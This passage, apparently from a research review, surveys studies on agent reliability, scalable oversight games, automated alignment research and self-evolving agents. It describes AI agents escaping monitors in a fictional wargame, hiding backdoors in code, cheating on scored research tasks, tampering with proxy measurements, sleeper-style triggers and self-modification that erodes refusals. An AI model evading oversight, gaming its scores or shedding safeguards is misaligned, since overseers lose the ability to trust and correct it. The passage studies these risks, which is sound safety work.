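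A model's abilities can also change after its main training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reasoning systems, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, do better with more computing time per answer. Results also depend heavily on how the question is worded and which test examples are chosen. This makes it hard to prove that a system cannot do something dangerous, since a different prompt might reveal the ability.

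### How accurate forecasts of test scores are

Forecasts are fairly accurate for a model that is already partly trained. The usual method fits an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network on the history of many training runs. It uses the scores from the first 20% of a run and the model's loss on individual tokens to forecast the remaining scores. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curve, even though the curve had the advantage of using the true future loss.

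The forecasts were off by two points on average, but the error varied widely between tasks. It was about 0.5 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of a passage, and 5.3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Always guessing the average BoolQ score from earlier models would have given an error of 7.0 points, so the BoolQ forecast was only a little better than that guess.

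The S-shaped curves were about four times less accurate on unfamiliar families of models than on new runs of familiar ones. Hu and colleagues' network picked the better of two training set-ups 76.6% of the time. They trained it on models with up to a billion weights and tested it on models with up to 12 billion.

Loss is a poor guide for comparing finished models from different developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested ways to predict how 18 models rank on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They measured agreement with the true ranking on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Loss on ordinary web text scored 0.36. They also fed each model worked solutions to the problems and recorded, for example, how often its top choice for the next token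 matched the solution. A combination of 80 such statistics, tuned on other tests, scored 0.81. Similar measures roughly halved the error of forecasts across an 18-fold increase in training compute, which is well short of the 125-fold increase that some expect by 2030.

Forecasts also have to remain accurate when developers change how they train models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of published models to estimate the best score that developers can normally reach on each test with a given amount of computing power, defined as the score that 98% of models should stay below. They then checked these estimates against models released in the following three months. With 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of training, for example, the estimate is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics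 problems.

On four of the six tests, the share of later models below the line was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But a two-point difference can mean that 4% of models beat the line, twice the 2% forecast. In mathematics, the line kept moving up as models did better with the same computing power. Zhang and colleagues checked these forecasts only at amounts of computing power that earlier models had already used, so they did not test predictions about larger models.

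Even an accurate forecast of a test score may not show how well a model will do real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". Some models have seen the test questions in training, and tests usually leave out the complications of a real workplace. In one study, an agent wrote code that ran, but people still had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The report considers everything from a plateau in capabilities to rapid acceleration plausible, and finds little agreement among experts.

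### Whether a model repeats its mistakes

An average score doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, measured this by giving models the same task many times. They split a model's error into two parts:

*error = bias² + variance.*

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it ranges from 0, where the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, where its mistakes cancel out on average. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

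Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model tries four times:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 80, 100, 80, 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

One question is what kind of failure to expect from very capable AI. A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, while a "hot mess" should fail in scattered ways, more like an industrial accident.

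The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which share a design and come in sizes up to 32 billion weights. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), tried to fix bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question unless noted otherwise. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability a model gives each option, and two other versions gave similar results.

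The clearest result is that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Inconsistency made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

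On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors overall. Error-incoherence can rise while total error falls because it is the share of error due to variance. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, but the share due to variance doubles from 25% to 50%.

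A simpler experiment showed the same pattern. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to follow a long path reliably.

Averaging n independent answers reduces error by dividing the variance by n, while the bias stays the same. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.05. An agent can't average bank transfers this way, because each attempt moves real money. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

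### Criticism of the "hot mess" result

LessWrong user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's results tended to show error-incoherence falling as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, it fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. He also thought the word "incoherence" was misleading, because an extremely capable system with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never fails.

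Members of the research team agreed, in comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that the word had caused confusion and that their blog post had overstated the implications for superintelligence. One maintained that the results on size are hard to summarise but that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and coherence "inconsistent" in their revised summary, and the effect of task length their most robust finding. That seems a fair reading of the data.

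RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away deceptive models. The reply was that a deceptive model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That is true only if the model does so on most attempts. Suppose a model deliberately sabotages 1% of its coding jobs and does the rest perfectly. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, bias² is 0.01² = 0.0001 and variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so error-incoherence is 99%. In general, a job that fails with probability q has an error-incoherence of 1 − q. The SWE-bench measure treats each software test this way, so it cannot distinguish rare, deliberate sabotage from random slips.

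*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions the finding that models are less consistent when they reason for longer. A short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain could support any of them. Longer attempts would then disagree more because of the question, whichever model was answering. This is a good objection to the claim that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, but the correlation still tells a supervisor to expect less repeatable mistakes in long attempts. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

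The team tested models available in the summer of 2025, which newer models have since surpassed. The results show how those older models failed, but confirming that current models follow the same pattern would require new measurements.

### How reliable agents are from run to run

More recent models appear in Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. These Princeton researchers borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months, the newest of which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used twelve metrics:

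| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
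| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The agents attempted two sets of tasks five times each. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

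To score the consistency of results, they start from the variance of a task with success rate p, which is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 50%, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)². The table compares this with error-incoherence, calculated for the same pass-or-fail task:

| Success rate | Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)² | Error-incoherence |
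|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

As an agent improves, its behaviour becomes more consistent and variance makes up a larger share of its error. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time behaves very consistently, but its few failures are departures from its usual behaviour, so nearly all its error counts as variance. Much of the argument about whether better models are more "coherent" confuses consistency with the share of error due to variance.

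Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different consistency. One agent might always complete 60 of 100 tasks and always fail the other 40, which gives a consistency of 1. Another might have a 60% chance of completing each task, which gives (0.2)² = 0.04. A manager can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second because it could fail any of them.

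Running each task only five times tends to make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time would score about 0.2 on average, rather than 0, because five runs cannot split evenly.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task often didn't complete it on every run. They tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. These results, from newer models than Hägele and colleagues tested, give some support to the view that size alone doesn't remove inconsistency.

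Newer models were better at matching their stated confidence to their success rate. But a supervisor can use confidence to decide which tasks to check only if it is higher on successes than on failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence matches its success rate perfectly, yet its reports are no help in choosing which tasks to check. Newer models' confidence distinguished successes from failures better on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse.

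Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. The latest models broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

The finding that reliability has barely improved depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues combine the metrics. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Two-thirds of the robustness score measures how well models handle failing tools and changed formats, and most models were already near the maximum on both. About two-ninths of the overall score therefore had little room to rise. The consistency scores were low and had room to rise, so they are better evidence of a real shortfall.

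The study also covers only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, and uses a language model to judge safety violations. Where they could, the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention even as agents become more capable, because capability guarantees reliability only when accuracy is perfect, and because people keep giving agents harder tasks as the agents improve. The argument is persuasive for agents at the edge of their abilities, but on routine tasks that an agent has long mastered, greater capability may well bring most of the reliability people want.

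### Single runs and rare failures

People who delegate work to an agent need to know how well it will do their task, and a high success rate is much harder to reach than a moderate one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites measurements in which the best agents completed half of the software tasks that take people just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks that take about 25 minutes. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, a 50% success rate at two hours would imply 80% at about 39 minutes, longer than the measured 25, and 99% at less than two minutes.

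Newer models can complete tasks far longer than these. METR, the research group that developed this measure, reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The result also doesn't show how long a task the model could complete 99% of the time.

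Rare failures are harder to predict, whether or not a weaker mind can predict a stronger one, because even 1,000 test runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000. Five runs of the 26 τ-bench tasks produce only 130 conversations, which have an 88% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and nobody could check an AI agent against such a target by running it and counting failures. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score so that averaging does not hide rare failures.

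When an agent handles many requests, the total number of failures becomes more predictable, even if no one can foresee which requests will fail. Suppose an agent handles a million requests a day and fails on one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the company running the agent can expect about 100 a day, and between 80 and 120 on most days, so it can hire enough staff to deal with them.

This works for mistakes that people can fix afterwards, as long as the failures are independent. But copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, so one unusual event, such as a change in the format of customers' bank statements, could make thousands of them fail on the same day. The company could not predict this from its record of about 100 failures a day.

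## Experiments on whether stronger models can be supervised and corrected

When nobody can predict a failure, people have to notice it and correct the system. Both are harder if the system is more capable than whoever checks it. Many proposals for scalable oversight therefore give the supervisor help, such as a second AI system that argues against the first. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check an even stronger one, so people only have to vouch for the first model. Anyone modeling a race between capability and oversight has to assume how well such checking works, but experiments can partly measure it.

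### Four games between a supervisor and its opponent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which a supervisor tries to stop an opponent from getting past it:

- **Mafia:** Five villagers, who act as supervisors, try to identify and vote out the one player who is secretly working against them.
- **Debate:** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the supervisor decides which is right.
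- **Backdoor Code:** One model hides a flaw in a working program, and the supervisor decides whether the program contains one.
- **Wargames:** One model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the supervisor plays its monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, giving each model one rating as a supervisor and another as an opponent in every game. The ratings predict results by this formula:

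*chance that the supervisor wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − supervisor's rating)/400)).*

A supervisor rated equal to its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. The chance falls to 9.1% if the supervisor is rated 400 points lower and rises to 90.9% if it is rated 400 points higher.

For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. They fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each game, and used the lines to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed if the target model were 400 general points stronger than the first supervisor:

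| Game | Supervisor's skill as general ability rises | Opponent's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays about level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays about level | 9.4% |

Debate looks best partly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Stronger models were better judges on three of the four question sets, but barely better on BoolQ.

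The steep rise in Backdoor Code is less alarming than it looks because the opponents became better at programming but not at concealment. More capable models wrote working flaws more often, but supervisors caught those flaws at about the same rate regardless of which model wrote them.

The 14 models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no supervisor faced an opponent 400 points stronger. The estimates for that gap assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data, but skill might level off instead. In a simple counting game that Engels and colleagues used as a preliminary test, skill stopped rising once models had found the winning strategy.

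### When extra steps of oversight help

Dividing a large gap into smaller steps makes each step easier, but each added step is another chance to fail. The study's equations show how these effects balance. Suppose the target model is 400 general points stronger than the first supervisor, and each general point adds one point of skill in the game for both supervisors and opponents. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

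The head start measures how much the task favours whoever is checking. If it is 400 points, the supervisor's game rating is 400 points higher than that of an opponent with equal general ability.

| Number of steps | No head start: each step | No head start: all steps | 400-point head start: each step | 400-point head start: all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
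| 4 | 36.0% | 1.7% | 84.9% | 52.0% |

Without a head start, the supervisor is the weaker player at every step, however small the step. To match the 9.1% success rate of a single step, it would have to win each of two steps at least 30.2% of the time (0.302² ≈ 0.091), but it wins only 24.0%. With the head start, halving the gap puts the supervisor 200 points ahead at each step. Two steps then match one if it wins each 70.7% of the time, and it wins 76.0%. Four steps do worse than two because the supervisor is already winning most of the time, so making each step easier doesn't make up for the extra chances to fail.

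Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when the slopes are equal and there is no head start. Even with an overwhelming head start, the best number of steps is only about 2.3 for a 400-point gap and 8.6 for a 1,500-point gap. Nested oversight can therefore only extend an advantage the supervisor already has. Its success depends largely on finding tasks in which checking is easier than evading a check for equally capable systems.

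The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, though in practice they may not be. A model that evades its supervisor becomes the next supervisor and could fail to catch others. But a later check might catch an earlier mistake, which the formula doesn't account for. If people must repeat the process, each round also has to be very likely to succeed. For example, if each round of oversight succeeds 99% of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control falls to 50% after 69 rounds.

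### Automated researchers that correct other models

More capable AI may also help people find ways to correct models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known problems in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), reward hacking (exploiting a proxy score instead of doing what the user wants) and invented claims.

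Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method was used to train a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety tests and rejected methods that made it significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

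A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model's result from 40% to 91%, for example, would close 85% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

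The agents reduced all ten problems. For every problem, the top-scoring methods also beat the untrained models on a safety test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and almost always improved behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

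Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the top score favours lucky measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Luck of that size could explain a narrow win, but not the difference on deception. The comparison shows that a cheap, fast search can find useful fixes, but not that agents have better research judgement than people.

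A monitor and a follow-up review confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The monitor read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. Checks that rely on written reasoning may become less dependable, since in September 2026 OpenAI found the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to monitor.

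In most of these experiments, a strong AI corrected a much weaker one, whereas the usual worry about oversight is that weaker overseers will have to correct stronger systems. In a smaller test closer to that worry, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution used some 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a simulated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had been working to improve its score on that same audit. The capability gap was also small, at 156 against 158 on an index of general capability, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

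Anthropic reports that, in another project, agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Progress on such problems is easy to overestimate if nobody can reliably judge the answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, automated research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model.

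Chen and colleagues largely avoid this difficulty by choosing problems with existing tests, and accept that their results may not extend to research without such tests. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better. They did not test whether the corrections last through extensive further training on other tasks.

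### Whether larger models are easier to correct

A method that works on a model 4.7 times larger may need much more training to do so. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured how much training it takes to correct seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. He froze each model's weights and trained a small add-on until the unwanted behaviour fell below a fixed rate and the model lost no more than two points on a general knowledge test.

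If every model needed the same number of examples, the computing power for a correction would grow in proportion to the model's size. Canale describes the actual growth as Nᵅ, where N is the number of weights. An α below 1 means that the cost of correction grows more slowly than the model. The last column below applies his estimates to the 144-fold increase from the smallest model to the largest:

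| Unwanted behaviour | How often untrained models showed it, from smallest to largest | Estimated α | Increase in computing power for a 144-fold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | Fell from 53% to 12% | −0.05 | 0.8-fold |
| Choosing risky answers about power, survival, wealth or accepting correction | Stayed between 37% and 48% | 0.48 | 11-fold |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | Rose from 61% to 96% | 0.83 | 62-fold |

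The estimate for agreeing with users includes two extra runs on the largest model, which Canale added because its first run was erratic. The margin of error includes values above and below 1, so the estimate doesn't settle whether correction becomes relatively easier or harder as models grow. Larger models did agree with users far more often before training, but correcting them didn't take more examples, so a problem can become more common with scale without taking more examples to fix.

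Correcting false answers took little training partly because the largest model was already close to the 10% target before this training. When Canale instead asked how much training would halve each model's own error rate, α rose to 0.57, with a range that included 1. The advantage of size also shrank among the larger models. For false and risky answers, fits that allow α to change with size put it at around 1 for the largest model. The advantage may therefore not continue beyond 72 billion weights.

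Canale repeated the tests of false and risky answers on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and again found α below 1. The result for risky answers depended on the smallest model, which lost general ability during training and never met the target. All these tests used questions with two possible answers, so the models may have partly learned the format. Canale also counted only the computing power used for training, not the effort of finding the problems.

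That omission matters most for hidden faults. Canale trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights to give a hostile reply whenever a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them were enough to remove it at every model size. Without knowledge of the trigger, 4,096 examples failed to remove it from four of the five models. Knowing the trigger made far more difference than model size. However, Canale had put the fault in a frozen add-on that the safety training could counteract but not edit, which may have made it unusually persistent.

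Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a way to catch deception during training. They trained a simple classifier to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. Answers it flagged went to a reliable but expensive reviewer. A cheap reviewer, simulated to prefer lies the classifier missed, judged the rest. With the classifier set to catch 99% of known lies, 34% of answers from a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights were undetected lies after training, compared with 14% for one with 405 billion.

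This is one of the more encouraging trends, but 14% is still high. If the detector had still caught 99% of lies, at most 1% of answers could have been undetected lies, even from a model that always lied. The detector must therefore have missed a much larger share of lies after training than before. It also raised too many false alarms to be practical when the training material differed too much from the examples the detector had learned from.

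In other experiments, researchers deliberately damage a model's behaviour and then try to repair it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three versions of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the models on correct answers to the same questions. The full model's harmfulness score fell from 0.80 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score for the mini and nano versions fell only from about 0.67 to roughly 0.55.

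OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so the results can only be arranged from smallest model to largest. The nano version was also trained with a learning rate setting one-twentieth of the others', which could explain its weak recovery but not the mini version's. The researchers also had an unusual advantage because they knew exactly which data had caused the harm and could use corrected versions of the same questions.

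Large models may be easier to repair because they respond more strongly to further training, including harmful training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that, across 13 models, larger ones tended to become more broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, with a correlation of 0.67. Models above 200 billion weights accounted for most of the trend. The effect was largest in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, while models with 4 and 8 billion barely changed. One 20-billion-weight model moved in the opposite direction, so size is not the only influence.

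A correction also has to last. Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that models tend to return towards the behaviour they learned in their original training, and that this tendency, which they call elasticity, is stronger in larger models. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), larger models in those experiments lost their alignment faster at first and more slowly afterwards.

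The return is incomplete, however. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that earlier training left a lasting trace even after researchers had reversed its visible effect. Models that had received more of the earlier training also realigned faster. A large model could therefore learn a correction from few examples, lose it quickly during later training, and then recover it quickly. For a system that keeps training itself, how long a correction lasts may matter more than how many examples it needs.

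### Supervising systems much stronger than their supervisors

In all of these experiments, researchers had some way to tell whether the supervisor or the correction had succeeded, because they knew who was playing Mafia, which answers were false and which trigger caused the hostile reply. People supervising a much stronger system may have no way to check, particularly when they ask it to solve problems they cannot solve themselves.

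Games can still expose weak methods. If a supervisor regularly misses flaws in short programs when the opponent is only slightly stronger, there is little reason to trust it with a much stronger system and a large codebase. Success in a game is weaker evidence, because Engels and colleagues instructed their models to play the opponent, whereas a model that had learned to deceive through training might behave differently. The escape in Wargames was also fictional, so neither side had to carry out its plans.

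The differences between games can help people choose how to supervise. They could give a supervisor more work on tasks where its skill rises faster than the opponent's, and keep tighter limits on tasks where the opponent's skill rises faster. Even this requires testing with larger capability gaps between the supervisor and the opponent.

Another limit on correcting chosen failures is that researchers must first recognise them, and an automated researcher can improve a score only if someone has written the test. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may have no test because they are too new, too rare or too minor in today's models. A minor failure could become dangerous in a much stronger successor.

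Canale suggests planting known faults to estimate how many faults an audit misses. Suppose auditors find 40 of 50 planted faults (80%) and also find 20 faults that nobody planted. If they catch both kinds equally often, there are about 25 unplanted faults and they have missed 5. But planted faults may be easier to find. If the auditors catch only 20% of the unplanted faults, there are about 100 and they have missed 80. They cannot determine from the planted faults which estimate is right, and the difference in how often they catch the two kinds could grow if stronger systems fail in ways that nobody would think to plant.

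## Experiments on agents that change themselves

In most experiments on supervision and correction, researchers decide what to change in a model and when. A self-evolving agent makes those decisions itself, often after every few tasks, so it can acquire faults that nobody planted. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) introduced the term misevolution for a loss of safe behaviour caused by an agent's self-modification.

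### How a self-evolving agent works

Self-evolving agents differ in what they change, but most repeat the same loop. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, separate the loop into steps. A customer service agent might go through them like this:

1. The agent acts. It settles a complaint by giving a refund, and the software records what it did.
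2. It receives feedback, such as a five-star rating.
3. It turns the record and the feedback into proposed changes. These could be a note for its memory ("refunds lead to high ratings"), a new tool, a different workflow or examples for retraining its weights.
4. A gate accepts one of the proposals or none, usually according to a proxy score such as the rating.
5. The agent saves the accepted change and starts the next task with it.

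The agent can go wrong even if every part of this loop works as intended. The refund may have been right for that customer, and the note is true of that case. But an agent that reads the note before handling every complaint may start offering refunds that nobody asked for. A good result on one task is evidence that a change was useful there, but only a weak reason to let the agent apply it everywhere.

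### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a working system that replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of every working version. In each round, it picks a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few successors. That version reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a missing feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower, because a mediocre version may lead to a better one.

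The original agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. After 80 rounds, the system solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models did not change, so the gains came from the software around them, such as better editing tools. Progress was smaller when the original agent wrote all the changes, which suggests that better versions were also better at improving themselves. It was also smaller when the system always built on its latest version instead of choosing from the archive.

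The Darwin Gödel Machine has also raised a proxy score by interfering with the measurement instead of fixing the fault that the measurement was supposed to detect. Moser and colleagues proved that a subtler drift is possible, in which the proxy rises and true quality falls even though nothing tampers with the gate.

The system cannot alter the procedure that selects and stores versions, but some other systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. That leaves no obvious pause in which to test the new version.

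### Four routes to misevolution

Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured coding ability. Shao and colleagues looked at what happens to safety when agents change their weights, memory, tools or workflow. These are their clearest before-and-after results:

| What the agent changed | Agent | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B, after three rounds of learning | Refused requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
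| Memory | The same agent | Carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | A coding system using Qwen2.5-72B, after 20 revisions | Refused requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | The same system | Carried out the harmful request | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The revised workflow may have refused less often without any change in the model's willingness to help. It made three independent attempts at each request and tended to choose the most detailed. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the workflow always chooses a non-refusal when there is one, it refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, which happens 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time. The measured rate was 5.6%. The match is probably partly luck, because a model refuses some requests more consistently than others, but it shows how a seemingly harmless selection step can remove most of a safeguard.

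Memory caused a different problem when agents learned which actions had earned good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. In one, a medical agent whose soothing replies had scored well told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. None of the seven models acted unsafely without the histories, but with them the models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average. Shao and colleagues designed the histories to mislead, so the figure measures how easily such histories can sway a model, not how often they would arise.

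Shao and colleagues also let a service agent build up its own history over 100 conversations. It behaved well until about the 60th, then abruptly got worse. The logs showed that it had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. They used only ten test questions at each check, but the case suggests that one bad lesson can be enough to cause such a decline.

Safety declined more gradually when models retrained their weights. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains itself to solve them. Safety scores fell in every version tested, and the scores of two models with 7 billion weights fell fairly steadily over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Most of the models tested were base models, which developers have not yet trained to behave as assistants, so they had less safe behaviour to lose than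 a finished chatbot. A separate agent that operates a computer did start with safeguards, but after training on tasks it chose for itself, it followed harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

Some of this loss may be ordinary forgetting. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents adapting to new subjects got worse at algebra they had already learned, and that workflows rewritten for complex tasks did worse on simple ones. A method designed to preserve old abilities reduced the loss.

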